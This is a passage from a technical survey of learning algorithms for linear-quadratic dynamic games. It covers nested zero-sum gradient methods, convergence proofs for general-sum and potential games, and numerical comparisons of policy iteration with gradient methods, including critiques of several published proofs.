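1. Choose a starting gain K₂ from the set Ω of gains for which Q − K₂ᵀR₂K₂ is at least ζ times the identity, where ζ is a small positive number.
2. Hold K₂ fixed. Player 1 now faces an ordinary regulator with state matrix A − B₂K₂ and state cost Q − K₂ᵀR₂K₂. Run gradient descent until it reaches the best reply.
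3. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to K₂ at that reply, and move K₂ a small step uphill.
4. If the new K₂ lies outside Ω, replace it with the nearest point of Ω, and return to step 2.

In step 3, player 2 can ignore how player 1's reply will change. The reply minimises the same total that player 2 maximises, so a small change in the reply has no first-order effect on that total.

The table shows the method applied to the example with r = 4, starting from k₂ = 0 with step size 0.1. The last two columns show a quasi-Newton version by Bu and colleagues, which also corrects for curvature. The equilibrium total is 1.7583.

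| Outer steps | Gradient: k₂ | Total | Quasi-Newton: k₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.6180 | 0 | 1.6180 |
| 1 | −0.1447 | 1.7501 | −0.1827 | 1.7581 |
| 2 | −0.1809 | 1.7580 | −0.1896 | 1.7583 |

The total rises at every step, and it never exceeds the equilibrium value because player 1 can always hold it to that value by playing its equilibrium gain. The proof relies on this increase, which is also why player 2 takes the outer steps. Zhang and colleagues could not show that any step size keeps the system stable when the minimising player takes them instead.

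For every K₂ in Ω, player 1 has a stabilising reply, namely its equilibrium gain. Against that gain, no policy of player 2 can raise the total above x(0)ᵀPx(0). When K₂ is in Ω, each step adds a positive amount to the total unless the state is zero. Since the total is finite, the state must converge to zero.

### How fast the nested method converges

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence rates for gradient, natural gradient and Gauss–Newton versions of the outer step. The inner descent converges linearly, so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. For the outer loop, they measure progress by the length of the projected step divided by twice the step size. The square of this measure, averaged over the first t steps, is at most a constant divided by t. This rate is sublinear, and halving the tolerance on the average can double the number of steps needed.

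The global result guarantees convergence to the equilibrium only if the projection is inactive at the limit, because a projected step can have length zero at the edge of Ω even where the gradient is not zero. Zhang and colleagues found no game in which the projection took effect, but they did not prove that it never does.

Close to the equilibrium the outer loop also converges linearly. For the Gauss–Newton version, each step multiplies the remaining gap by at most

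1 − 2ημζ/(J⋆ + ϑ)

where J⋆ is the equilibrium total, μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x(0)x(0)ᵀ, and ϑ is a nonnegative constant. The guarantee is weak when ζ is small, which it must be if condition 2 barely holds.

### Removing the projection

Bu and colleagues drop condition 2 and the projection. The leader takes natural-gradient or quasi-Newton steps, and the follower responds optimally after each step. They assume that a stabilising equilibrium exists and that the total has the right curvature there.

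Without condition 2, the follower's state cost may be negative in some directions, so a finite total cost no longer proves that the system is stable. Bu and colleagues instead use the whole cost matrix P. Suppose player 2 leads. With a small enough step, a natural-gradient update never lowers xᵀPx for any x, and P never exceeds its equilibrium value. Suppose that somewhere along the step the follower lost the ability to stabilise the system. The cost matrices up to that point stay between two fixed bounds, so they have a limit point, which also solves the follower's Riccati equation. Comparing this solution with the previous matrix shows that its gain stabilises the system, which is a contradiction.

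A plain gradient step raises the total averaged over starting states, but it may move some entries of the cost matrix the wrong way. The argument therefore does not cover a leader who uses plain gradients, though the follower may use them.

With natural-gradient steps, the sum of the squared gradients over all steps is finite, so the smallest squared gradient so far falls at least as fast as one over the number of steps. Near the equilibrium, convergence is linear. With quasi-Newton steps, the gap to the equilibrium value after each step is at most a constant times the square of the gap before it. In the example with r = 4, the gap falls from 0.14 to 0.0002 and then to less than a billionth.

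Player 2 can lead if its total, after player 1's best reply, curves downwards at the equilibrium, and player 1 can lead if the corresponding condition holds for it. Both conditions hold in the example. The method also requires a starting gain for the leader to which the follower has a stabilising reply. Finding one can be difficult in general, but when player 2 leads, K₂ = 0 works if player 1 can stabilise the system alone and the usual detectability condition holds.

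Bu and colleagues also object that membership in Ω does not ensure that player 1 can stabilise the system. This is true in general, but condition 1 rules the problem out, by the argument above that bounds the total. Their other objection, that the projected method requires a suitable ζ in advance, is still valid.

### When both players move at once

Nesting gives the outer player a fixed function to maximize. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, player 1 tries to lower the total while player 2 tries to raise it, and neither method's proof applies.

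When condition 1 holds, simultaneous gradient steps that start close to the equilibrium still converge to it if they are small enough, whatever the ratio of the learning rates. The off-diagonal blocks of the game Jacobian are negative transposes of each other, so they cancel in its symmetric part and leave only each player's own curvature, which is positive definite under condition 1. In the example with r = 4, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are about 6.14 ± 4.27i, so gains near the equilibrium spiral into it for any common step size below about 0.22.

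Zhang and colleagues do not prove convergence for simultaneous play from distant starting points, where a step could make the system unstable. They simulated simultaneous play in two games with three state coordinates, one of which violates condition 2. Simultaneous gradient steps converged in the second game, as did the nested method and a variant that cuts the inner loop short. The total did not always change monotonically. Two games that are both close to stable without control are weak evidence that simultaneous play converges in general.

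### Learning when the dynamics are unknown

The nested method can run on simulated trajectories alone. Player 2 tries random perturbations of its gain, waits for player 1 to relearn its reply to each one, and estimates the gradient from the resulting totals. Zhang and colleagues give the algorithm and expect guarantees like those for the one-player problem, but don't prove them. Because of the nesting, a single outer step takes about 100,000 trajectories with 100 perturbations per estimate and 10 inner steps.

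The algorithm in Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026), *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, learns from one continuing run of a noisy system instead. It estimates A, B₁ and B₂ by regression on past states and actions. The estimated game may have no equilibrium, even if the true game has one. The algorithm therefore moves from its last usable model towards the new estimate only as far as the Riccati equation remains solvable with a fixed safety margin. Both players then use the equilibrium gains of that model, plus a little random noise to keep the data informative. The gains change only when the data have grown enough, which happens a logarithmic number of times.

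Regret is the accumulated cost minus what the equilibrium would have cost over the same period. Wang and colleagues prove that the magnitude of the regret after T steps is at most of order √T, so the average regret per step tends to zero. Nearly all of the bound comes from the random noise, whose variance they set to 1/√T. Errors in the gains contribute only about log²T, because the cost is flat at the equilibrium and so small errors change it in proportion to their squares.

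The logarithmic term relies on Wang and colleagues' assumption that the information in the data grows in proportion to time in every direction, which is hard to reconcile with such weak noise. As the gains settle, each action becomes almost a fixed multiple of the state, and the noise alone adds information at a rate of only 1/√T per step. Repeating their calculation with this slower growth gives a contribution of about √T from the gain errors too, with extra logarithmic factors, so the order of the bound hardly changes.

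The bound also requires both players to run the same algorithm, so it doesn't apply against an opponent who does something else. The algorithm needs an initial model that already passes the solvability check. In a 50,000-step simulation with a three-dimensional state, the regret divided by √t stayed bounded.

This method does not need condition 2, but it still requires R₂ − B₂ᵀPB₂ to be positive definite. Cai and Cao point out that earlier work assumed such a constraint on the maximiser's weight without working out which weights satisfy it. They derive a directly checkable condition for controllers and attackers that act through unreliable wireless channels.

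### Why the proofs do not carry over

The proofs for the nested methods need a single cost that one player minimises and the other maximises. In a general-sum game, the follower's reply minimises its own separate cost, so a change in the reply affects the leader's cost to first order. A leader who accounts for this generally ends up somewhere other than a Nash equilibrium. For example, in the hand-solved game with a = 5, a leader at the equal equilibrium would cut its effort because it knows that the follower will make up most of the difference.

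If the leader ignores the effect and follows only its own partial gradient, the resting points are again Nash equilibria, but they may be unstable. At the equal equilibrium of the same game, the slope of the leader's gradient after the follower's reply is det M/M₂₂ = −9.49/7.36 ≈ −1.29. Because this slope is negative, the leader moves away from the equilibrium even though the follower replies perfectly at every step. In a zero-sum game that satisfies condition 1, the corresponding slope is always positive.

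## Convergence proofs for general-sum games

Gradient learning can reach the same equilibrium from every starting point only if the game has a single equilibrium, because every player's gradient is zero at an equilibrium and players who start there stay there. Global convergence proofs for general-sum games therefore either assume a unique equilibrium or restrict the game until it has one. They also need a substitute for the single objective that one player minimizes and the other maximizes in a zero-sum game. Papers have used a finite horizon, identical players, a very large population, or a potential function, which tracks every player's incentive.

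### Finite games and the noise condition

Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium*, treat games with T steps and any number of players N. Every Qᵢ and Rᵢ is positive definite, Gaussian noise with covariance W disturbs the state at each step, and each player's gain may change from step to step. Hambly et al. assume that the backward recursion has exactly one solution, so the game has exactly one equilibrium. All players update simultaneously with the natural gradient.

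The proof measures player i's progress by the cost it would have if all the other players already used their equilibrium gains. With the others fixed, player i faces a one-player regulator problem, so this cost is gradient dominated. A gradient descent step on it would shrink the gap to player i's equilibrium cost by a constant factor.

The player's actual gradient differs from this one because the others have not yet reached equilibrium. The main step of the proof bounds the difference by the distance of the others' gains from equilibrium, and then bounds that distance by the others' own gaps. If the shrinking outweighs the error, the sum of all the gaps falls by a constant factor at every update, which is a linear rate. The noise condition guarantees this:

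σ⁵/‖S⋆‖ > 20(N−1)²T²d · β⁴(C + ψ)⁴G²/(q²r²)

- σ is the smallest eigenvalue of W or of the average of x(0)x(0)ᵀ, whichever is smaller.
- S⋆ is the sum of the average of x(t)x(t)ᵀ over all steps at equilibrium, and d is the number of state coordinates.
- β is the largest norm of any input matrix, and q and r are the smallest eigenvalues of any Qᵢ and any Rᵢ.
- C is the largest equilibrium cost. ψ is the largest amount by which any player's starting gains raise its cost above the equilibrium cost while the others play their equilibrium gains.
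- G is 1 + ρ̄² + … + ρ̄²⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾, where ρ̄ > 1 bounds how much the closed loop can stretch the state in one step during learning.

Doubling both W and the average of x(0)x(0)ᵀ multiplies each side of the condition by 16, so it doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Hambly and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring enough noise because σ raises the left-hand side, but noise also raises the costs on the right.

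The condition in fact requires each player to have little influence, whatever the noise. Each coordinate of the state has an average square of at least σ at each of the T + 1 times, so C is at least qd(T + 1)σ. Similarly, ‖S⋆‖ is at least (T + 1)σ, and G is at least T. Substituting these bounds cancels σ and leaves

β²q/r < 1/√(20(N−1)²T⁴(T+1)⁵d⁵)

For two players, two coordinates and ten steps, the right-hand side is about one millionth. The first limit-cycle game of Mazumdar and colleagues, which Hambly and colleagues simulate with T = 10, has β²q/r = 2, so no amount of noise can make it satisfy the condition.

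Hambly and colleagues list a two-player game with T = 2 and a three-player game with T = 1 as examples that satisfy the condition, but neither satisfies the formula as printed. In the two-player game the left-hand side is about 0.0000036 and the right-hand side is at least 0.0011, and in the three-player game the left-hand side is about 200 times too small. The condition is easier to meet in large populations. If each player's input matrix shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of players, the right-hand side falls like 1/N², so the condition eventually holds.

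### Why finite-horizon learning converges

When the players know the dynamics, noise does not affect the gains that the natural gradient produces. The rule divides out the state's covariance, leaving the update K − 2ηE, which depends only on the cost matrices, the dynamics and the current gains. The noise condition is therefore a requirement of the proof method and does not explain why the rule converges.

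The finite horizon explains this, because the update of the last step's gains does not depend on the gains at any other step. That update is a linear iteration governed by Φ, the matrix of the linear system that determines the equilibrium gains. The block of Φ for players i and j is BᵢᵀPᵢBⱼ, with Rᵢ added when i = j. For small η, the last step's gains converge from every start if all eigenvalues of Φ have positive real parts. Once they have settled, the gains one step earlier follow the same kind of iteration with their own Φ, and so on back to the first step.

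The natural gradient therefore converges linearly from any starting gains if every Φ along the equilibrium has this property. With a scalar state and positive weights, the eigenvalues of Φ are always positive, so the natural gradient finds the only equilibrium of a finite-horizon version of the hand-solved game with a = 5, even though the infinite-horizon game has a saddle.

With two coordinates, a unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence, because Φ can have a negative eigenvalue. Suppose that in a one-step game player i's action uᵢ is added to xᵢ, A is the identity, R₁ = R₂ = 1, and the terminal weights are [1 3; 3 10] and [10 3; 3 1]. Then Φ = [2 3; 3 2], with eigenvalues 5 and −1. The equilibrium is unique, but the natural gradient moves away from it. At every noise level, each update multiplies by 1 + 2η any error that raises one player's gain and lowers the other's by the same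 amount.

The simulations by Hambly and colleagues fit this account. In the ten-step version of the limit-cycle game, players who started within 0.25 of the equilibrium gains came within 0.5 per cent of their equilibrium costs in 1,000 updates, for every noise variance tested from 0 (no noise) to 10. The simulations therefore show that a finite horizon combined with the natural gradient avoids the cycle, but not that noise does.

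One noise-free run, with a starting radius of 0.42 and a step size of 0.001, appeared to diverge over 10,000 updates. The run may have been too short, because the smallest eigenvalue of Φ at the game's last time step is about 0.011, so the slowest error there shrinks by only a fifth in 10,000 updates. Other noise-free runs converged when player 2's step size was ten times larger, or when the players had a smaller starting radius and made 100,000 updates.

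Noise matters more when players estimate their gradients. In a five-step game with 200 simulated trajectories per estimate, learning diverged at noise variances of 0.001 or less and fluctuated strongly at 0.01. At 0.1 the players came within 5 per cent of their equilibrium costs in 300 updates. This is probably because the players must estimate the state's covariance and invert it. Without noise the state varies little in some directions, and the inversion magnifies estimation errors. Players can also create this variation by adding random exploration to their actions.

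### Identical players who interact through averages

Roudneshin, Arabneydi and Aghdam (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Nonzero-sum Linear Quadratic Deep Structured Games*, study an infinite-horizon, discounted game among n identical players. Each has its own state and feels the others only through the average state x̄ and average action ū:

xᵢ(t+1) = A xᵢ(t) + B uᵢ(t) + Ā x̄(t) + B̄ ū(t) + noise

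Every player observes its own state and the average state. There is an equilibrium in which all players use the same two gains, θ and θ̄, in the policy uᵢ = −θ(xᵢ − x̄) − θ̄x̄, so the number of parameters to learn does not depend on n.

Roudneshin and colleagues assume that the Riccati equation for these shared gains has exactly one stable solution, and that the solutions of finite games converge to it. In their algorithm, one player takes gradient or natural-gradient steps on its own cost, and the others copy its new gains after each step.

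This copying lets the algorithm avoid the saddles of independent learning. The hand-solved game nearly belongs to the class. With n = 2, A = B = 0, Ā = 5 and B̄ = 2, both states equal the shared state after one step, but meeting every assumption requires a little discounting and tiny extra weights on the averages. The equal equilibrium is a saddle only because gaps between the players' gains grow, and players who copy one another never develop a gap. The two unequal equilibria still exist, but they do not violate the uniqueness assumption, which covers only shared gains.

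The theorem's proof of a linear rate has a gap. Let J(θ) be the cost when every player uses the gains θ. The proof bounds the excess of J(θ) over the equilibrium cost by a constant times the square of the learner's gradient. Such a bound holds in a one-player problem because the gradient vanishes only at the minimum of the cost, but in a game the equilibrium does not minimise the players' common cost, so this argument does not carry over.

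The bound fails in the hand-solved game. If both players use gains slightly below 2.338, each player's cost rises by about 5.2 times the shortfall, but the squared gradient shrinks with the square of the shortfall, so no constant can make the bound hold close to the equilibrium. Hambly and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each player's progress with the other players held at their equilibrium gains.

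The algorithm may still converge where its proof fails. In the hand-solved game, the only direction left under copying has a positive eigenvalue, 15.34, so learning converges from nearby starting points. The proof does hold in the limit of infinitely many players with Ā = B̄ = 0, because one player's effect on the average vanishes and the problem splits into two ordinary regulator problems, one for xᵢ − x̄ and one for x̄.

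Roudneshin and colleagues report convergence in simulations with 100 players and known dynamics, where the natural gradient converged faster than the plain one. With 10 players and estimated gradients, the gains reached their equilibrium values after 6,000 iterations, which took about 10 hours on a laptop-class processor. These games do not satisfy the theorem's requirement that the combined weight matrices be positive definite, so the simulations are evidence of convergence in a somewhat wider class of games than the theorem covers.

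Mean-field games assume an infinite population, so no single player can affect the population averages. Each player solves a regulator problem that takes the averages as given, and at equilibrium the averages must match what the players produce. *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games* (2025) allows the strength of interaction to differ between pairs of players. It proves that policy gradient converges linearly to the equilibrium, first for the slope of each player's policy, then for its intercept, and finally for the averages. The main step shows that the slopes stay within a fixed bound during learning, so one gradient-dominance constant holds for the whole population and the convergence rate is the same for every player.

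### Penalties and local guarantees

Li and colleagues penalize departures from a reference policy. The penalty guarantees only local convergence, but it can also remove equilibria. In the hand-solved game with the equal equilibrium as the reference, the two unequal equilibria disappear once the penalty's weight exceeds about 0.69, which is also the weight at which the equal equilibrium starts to attract gradient play.

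*Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) proves that policy iteration converges locally, without changing the costs, in continuous-time, N-player games whose noise includes sudden jumps. If a ball of gains around the starting point lies in a region where every joint improvement step has a unique solution, and the theorem's other conditions hold, the gains and cost matrices converge geometrically to an equilibrium. The game may have other equilibria, since the theorem describes only the neighbourhood of the start. The theorem cannot cover the equal equilibrium of the hand-solved game, because policy iteration moves away from it.

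### How narrow the class of potential games is

In a potential game, when one player changes its policy, its cost changes by the same amount as a shared function Π. Independent gradient steps are then gradient steps on Π, so the players cannot cycle as players in other general-sum games can. A smooth game has a potential exactly when its game Jacobian is symmetric at every policy.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* cites a proof that independent natural-gradient play with constant learning rates converges to an equilibrium in potential games with finitely many states and actions. LQ games have infinitely many states, and very few of them have a potential when players observe the whole state.

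Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, find the exact conditions under which a two-player game with a scalar state and a finite horizon is a potential game. From the second step on, both players must put the same weights on the state and on both players' actions. Only the first-step weights may differ, and they must satisfy one equation. The game is therefore almost a team problem with a single common cost.

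No standard scalar game of two or more steps is a potential game under full-state feedback. One player's feedback gain at an early step changes the state, and so changes how much effort the other player makes later. For the two players' incentives to match, as a potential game requires, both players' costs must weight that effort equally. In the standard game, each player's cost includes its own effort but not the other's.

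Under open loop, actions do not respond to the state, and the players may have different weights on their own effort. Hosseinirad and colleagues point out that two earlier papers overlooked the difference between open loop and feedback and wrongly classified such games as potential games under feedback too. They expect the conditions to be about as strict when the state has several coordinates, but have not proved it. Some combinations of A and Bᵢ might relax them slightly.

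### Why a stationary point may fail to be an equilibrium

Hosseinirad and colleagues obtain a larger class of potential games by giving each player its own state, which only its own actions affect, and a policy uᵢ = −kᵢxᵢ that depends on that state alone. Each player's cost may still depend on the other players' states and actions. Such a game has a potential if, for every pair of players, both costs put the same weight on the product of the two players' states, and likewise for the product of their actions. Vehicles keeping a formation meet this condition when both vehicles in each pair put the same weight on their spacing error.

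The potential is then the cost of a single controller that sets all the gains but must base each action on one player's state. Any minimiser of this cost is an equilibrium. Hosseinirad and colleagues argue that a minimiser always exists because the cost grows without bound when any gain does.

That argument has an exception. If an early gain brings a state to zero, later gains do not affect the cost, however large they are. Suppose x(t+1) = u(t) and x(0) = 1, with unit weights on effort and on the distances of x(1) from 0 and x(2) from 1. The player's ideal is x(1) = 0 and u(1) = 1/2, but u(1) is a gain times x(1). Getting closer to this ideal always requires a larger second gain, so no best gain exists. When no such case arises, at least one equilibrium exists.

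The earlier proof that a zero gradient implies a best reply required each player to observe the full state. Here the other players' states enter a player's cost but not its policy. If the starting states are correlated, a player can infer something about the others' states from its own. The player's earlier gains affect how useful this information is at a later step, so dynamic programming, which chooses the last gain first, doesn't work. Setting the gradient to zero then gives nonlinear equations that can have several solutions.

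A stationary point need not be an equilibrium, as a two-step example shows. Two vehicles on a line each move by x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Each minimizes the squared distance between them at times 1 and 2, plus its own squared effort. Their starting positions have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ½. The policies are stationary but not an equilibrium when vehicle 1 uses gains of 1 and then 13, and vehicle 2 uses 0.6 and then 0.5.

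Vehicle 1's first gain takes it to position 0, so its second gain has no effect on its cost. If the first gain changed slightly, the second gain would affect the cost, and when the second gain is 13, that effect exactly cancels the direct effect of changing the first. Vehicle 2 is chasing a target at 0, and its gains are optimal for that target. All the gradients are therefore zero, but vehicle 1 could lower its cost from 1.2 to 0.57 by switching to gains of 0.5 and 0.4.

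This point is a saddle of the potential, and gradient descent with small steps avoids it from almost every starting point. A local minimum where some player is not playing a best response would be a more serious obstacle. Hosseinirad and colleagues neither give an example of such a minimum nor rule one out. They also show that standard proofs for controllers with limited information do not apply, because those proofs need a property called quadratic invariance, which does not hold here.

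Their convergence result is correspondingly weak. With suitable step sizes, the potential falls at every update and its gradient tends to zero, but they give no rate and no guarantee that the limit is an equilibrium. Each player may scale its own step, but all the steps share a common factor, which the proof obtains by searching along the potential. Independent learners would need some way to agree on this factor.

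If the starting states are uncorrelated, each player's best reply depends only on its own dynamics and costs, and the game separates into one-player problems.

### Games that almost have a potential

*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (Plank and Zhang, 2026) allows the potential to match the players' costs only approximately. A function Φ is an α-potential if, whenever one player changes its policy, the change in that player's cost differs from the change in Φ by at most α. At a minimum of Φ, no player can lower its cost by more than α by deviating.

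For example, suppose each of two players has a cost equal to its own effort cost plus a multiple of D, the expected squared distance between the players added up over the game. Player 1 puts weight 1 on D, and player 2 puts weight 0.8 on it. Let Φ be the sum of both players' effort costs plus 0.9D. When either player changes its policy, the change in its effort cost affects its total cost and Φ equally, so the changes in those two quantities differ only by 0.1 times the change in D. If no allowed policy makes D larger than 4, α is at most 0.4. If both players put the same weight on D, α is zero.

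In general, Plank and Zhang bound α by a constant that depends on how large the states can become, multiplied by

C_Q = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Qⁱᵢⱼ − Qʲⱼᵢ|

Here Qⁱᵢⱼ is the weight that player i puts on the product of its own state and player j's. C_Q is the largest sum of any one player's mismatches with all the others, which is 0.2 in the example.

The game has a finite horizon in continuous time. Each player's state has independent noise and an independent starting value, and each player observes only its own state. Plank and Zhang also assume that Φ is convex, which is always true if the players pay for their distances from one another with nonnegative weights. The policies have the form

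uᵢ = −kᵢ(t)(xᵢ − the mean of xᵢ) + gᵢ(t)

This form solves the problem of the previous class by splitting each cost into two independent parts. The slopes kᵢ affect only the variances of the states, and the intercepts gᵢ affect only their means. Because the states are independent, each player's slope problem is separate from the others'. The intercepts work like open-loop schedules for the means, and the potential is strongly convex in them.

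If C_Q = 0, the main proof step treats the players' independent updates as gradient descent on Φ. From any bounded start, the slopes converge linearly because of gradient dominance, and the intercepts do so because of strong convexity. These properties also imply that the equilibrium is unique within this class of policies. The computation needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to N and to log(1/ε).

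Players here don't observe each other's states, so a player's action cannot change what the others do later. This removes the incentive that weakens effort in the hand-solved game, where players do less and let the others respond. The resulting policies form an equilibrium only among policies that use a player's own state. A player who could see the others' random movements would usually do better by responding to them.

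If C_Q > 0, the players' gradients are biased estimates of the gradient of Φ. Plank and Zhang use projection to bound the intercepts and prove linear convergence to an approximate equilibrium. The abstract describes the error as proportional to the asymmetry C_Q, but the discussion after the theorem gives its order as N·C_Q². This bound tends to zero as the number of players N grows if each pairwise mismatch shrinks faster than N^(−1.5). Unlike mean-field approximations, the theorem does not require the interactions themselves to vanish.

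In simulations, learning did better than this bound. The games had ten players, a horizon of 1, and random one-way links between players, each present with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Even without the projection, the players' gains converged linearly to the exact equilibrium until sampling error dominated. At probability 0.5, a player's mismatches with the others add up to 4.5 on average, so N·C_Q² is typically above 200 and the bound guarantees very little.

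The short horizon probably explains much of the difference. For costs on distances, a player's excess is the total weight that others put on their distance to the player, minus the total weight that the player puts on its distance to them. If every player's excess is less than π²/(2T²), where T is the horizon, the gradients of the intercepts are strongly monotone. Small steps then converge linearly to the exact equilibrium, whether or not the game has a potential. For T = 1 the limit is about 4.9. At probability 0.5 the excess has a standard deviation of about 2.1, so most of the random networks satisfy the condition. The limit shrinks with the square of the horizon, so the condition is much stricter for longer horizons.

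### Comparing the assumptions

Hambly and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is unique, while Roudneshin and colleagues assume uniqueness only among equilibria with shared gains. In Plank and Zhang's work, uniqueness follows from convexity, symmetry and independent noise. The local results allow several equilibria but do not determine which one players reach from a distant start. None of the global results covers players who observe the full state and learn independently over an infinite horizon, the setting in which Mazumdar and colleagues found cycles.

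| Result | Game | Main assumptions | What learning reaches | Is the equilibrium unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hambly and colleagues | Finite horizon, full state | Weak influence and enough noise | The equilibrium, at a linear rate | Assumed |
| Roudneshin and colleagues | Infinite horizon, own state and average | Identical players who copy one learner | The shared-gain equilibrium (the proof has a gap) | Assumed for shared gains; others may exist |
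| *Policy Optimization for Continuous-time Linear-Quadratic Graphon Mean Field Games* | Infinite population | No player affects the averages | The equilibrium, at a linear rate | Required for global convergence |
| Li and colleagues | Infinite horizon, full state, with a penalty | A large penalty and a stabilising reference | A nearby, biased equilibrium | Not in general |
| *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* | Continuous time, full state | A suitable start | A nearby equilibrium, geometrically | No |
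| Hosseinirad and colleagues | Finite horizon, own state | Matching cross-weights | A stationary point, with no rate | No |
| Plank and Zhang, C_Q = 0 | Finite horizon, own state | Matching cross-weights, independent noise, convex potential | The equilibrium, at a linear rate | Forced, for policies of the given form |
| Plank and Zhang, C_Q > 0 | Finite horizon, own state | Independent noise, convex potential | An approximate equilibrium, at a linear rate | Not forced |

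## Numerical tests of other algorithms and of learning from data

When players observe the full state of an infinite-horizon general-sum game, there is no proof that independent learning converges from every starting point. Researchers have instead tested algorithms on examples and worked out when an algorithm converges if it starts near an equilibrium. Most of these algorithms solve an equation exactly instead of taking small gradient steps. Some need a model of the system, and others use data instead.

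### Policy iteration against gradient methods

The policy iteration of Guan and colleagues starts from gains that keep the system stable. In each round, the players evaluate their current gains and then solve jointly for the new ones, whereas in Gauss–Newton each player replies to the others' old gains.

The first test uses the stable game in which Mazumdar and colleagues found a limit cycle. From gains within 0.1 of an equilibrium, policy iteration, Gauss–Newton and the natural gradient with η = 0.1 all converged to it, and policy iteration took far fewer steps than the other two. The natural gradient drops the factor S, so its convergence is consistent with the suspicion that starting states lying nearly along one direction helped cause the cycle. From a start within 0.5 of the equilibrium, the natural gradient failed, but the other two still converged.

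Guan and colleagues then drew 1,000 random two-player games and 1,000 with four players. Each game had four state coordinates and two actions per player. They drew the matrix entries from a standard normal distribution, rescaled A so that the system was stable without control, and started all gains at zero. They counted a run as successful if it reached the equilibrium that the Riccati recursion finds from the terminal costs Qᵢ.

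| Method | Successes, two players | Average steps | Successes, four players | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, η = 0.1 | 5 | 139 | 0 | – |
| Gauss–Newton, η = ½ | 880 | 161 | 8 | 1,259 |
| Policy iteration | 960 | 7 | 945 | 7 |

Guan and colleagues suggest that policy iteration avoids overshooting because each player takes the others' new gains into account. Scalar games support this, as the next table shows. It gives the factor by which each round multiplies a small error in the gains when the error is in the worst direction. The first game is the hand-solved one with a = 5, at an unequal equilibrium. The second has four identical players, all weights equal to 1 and a = 0.9, so it is stable without control and has a unique equilibrium.

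| Update | Two players, a = 5 | Four players, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration (joint) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Gauss–Newton, all at once | 0.77 | 1.64 |
| Gauss–Newton, one player at a time | 0.59 | 0.51 |

If four players all have gains that are slightly too low, each raises its gain enough to make up for the other three, and their combined overshoot is 64 per cent larger than the original error. The overshoot grows with the number of players, which probably explains the fall from 880 successes to 8.

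Part of the gap comes from the step sizes, though. In the four-player scalar game, Gauss–Newton converges from nearby starting points if η is below about 0.38. The natural gradient has a similar limit. With one player and η = 0.1, it overshoots near the optimum whenever R + BᵀPB has an eigenvalue above 10, which is likely with random matrices of this size. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might help the gradient methods but call it laborious. The table therefore compares policy iteration with untuned gradient methods, though policy iteration does have the real advantage of not needing tuning.

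The success criterion counts a method as failing if it finds any equilibrium other than the Riccati recursion's, so the table cannot show whether a method found an equilibrium that the recursion misses. The paper concludes that policy iteration always reached the recursion's equilibrium, but the table has 40 exceptions with two players and 55 with four, which the paper does not explain.

The random games may not resemble real ones either. Engineers often need control because a system is unstable, and the matrices of real systems have structure, such as actuators that affect only some coordinates. A scalar game with positive weights has exactly one equilibrium if the system is stable without control. Testing only stable systems may therefore leave out many of the games with several equilibria, where it matters which one an algorithm finds.

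Policy iteration can also make a stable system unstable, which cannot happen with one player. Take three identical players with a = 1.5, state weights of 0.001 and effort weights of 1. If each uses a gain of 0.28, the state shrinks by about a third at every step. The joint update lowers each gain to about 0.148, because each player expects the other two to keep the state under control. The closed-loop factor becomes 1.055, so the costs are infinite and the next evaluation step has no meaning.

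### Lyapunov and Riccati iterations

*Nash equilibria for scalar LQ games* (Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, 2023) proposes four iterative algorithms for scalar games. *Nash equilibria for linear quadratic discrete-time dynamic games* (Nortmann, Monti and colleagues, 2024) extends them to states with several coordinates. The updates solve either Lyapunov or Riccati equations.

One step of each type in the hand-solved game with a = 5 shows the difference. Suppose the gains are 3 and 2, so that the closed-loop factor is 0. In a Lyapunov iteration, the players first compute the costs of these gains, P₁ = 10 and P₂ = 5. Each then takes its best action for those costs, with the other's gain unchanged:

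k₁ = 10·(5 − 2)/(1 + 10) ≈ 2.727 and k₂ = 5·(5 − 3)/(1 + 5) ≈ 1.667

In a Riccati iteration, each player solves its one-player problem with the other's gain fixed, so the new gains are the best responses, 2.703 and 1.618. A Lyapunov step takes less computation because its equation is linear, but it doesn't go all the way to the best response.

Near an equilibrium, the two types of update agree to first order. When a player is at its best response, a small change in its own gain alone doesn't change its cost matrix to first order. Its new gain therefore depends, to first order, only on the errors in the other players' gains, and in the same way for both types of update.

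The local convergence test uses this dependence by linearising the update at the equilibrium and checking whether every eigenvalue of the resulting matrix has absolute value below 1. If so, the iteration converges from every start close enough to the equilibrium. In the hand-solved game with simultaneous updates, the largest absolute value is about 1.08 at the equal equilibrium and 0.77 at the unequal ones.

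Building the matrix requires the equilibrium gains and cost matrices, which the iteration is meant to find, so one cannot use the test to predict whether a run will succeed. After a successful run, it mostly confirms what is already clear from the run. It is more useful for comparing algorithms at an equilibrium found by other means, and for explaining why an algorithm never finds a particular one. It does not determine how close to the equilibrium the iteration must start in order to converge.

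### The order of updates

Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, study continuous-time games in which the random shocks grow with the state and the players' actions. In their method, players take turns evaluating their costs and improving their gains, each responding to the others' latest gains. They prove that no update can make the system unstable, where stability means that the average squared size of the state tends to zero. The one-player argument applies because the other players' gains stay fixed during each update.

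With two players, Handwerker and colleagues prove that one round of turn-taking shrinks a small error as much as two rounds of simultaneous updates. The same equilibria therefore attract or repel under both schemes, and which player goes first does not affect the speed.

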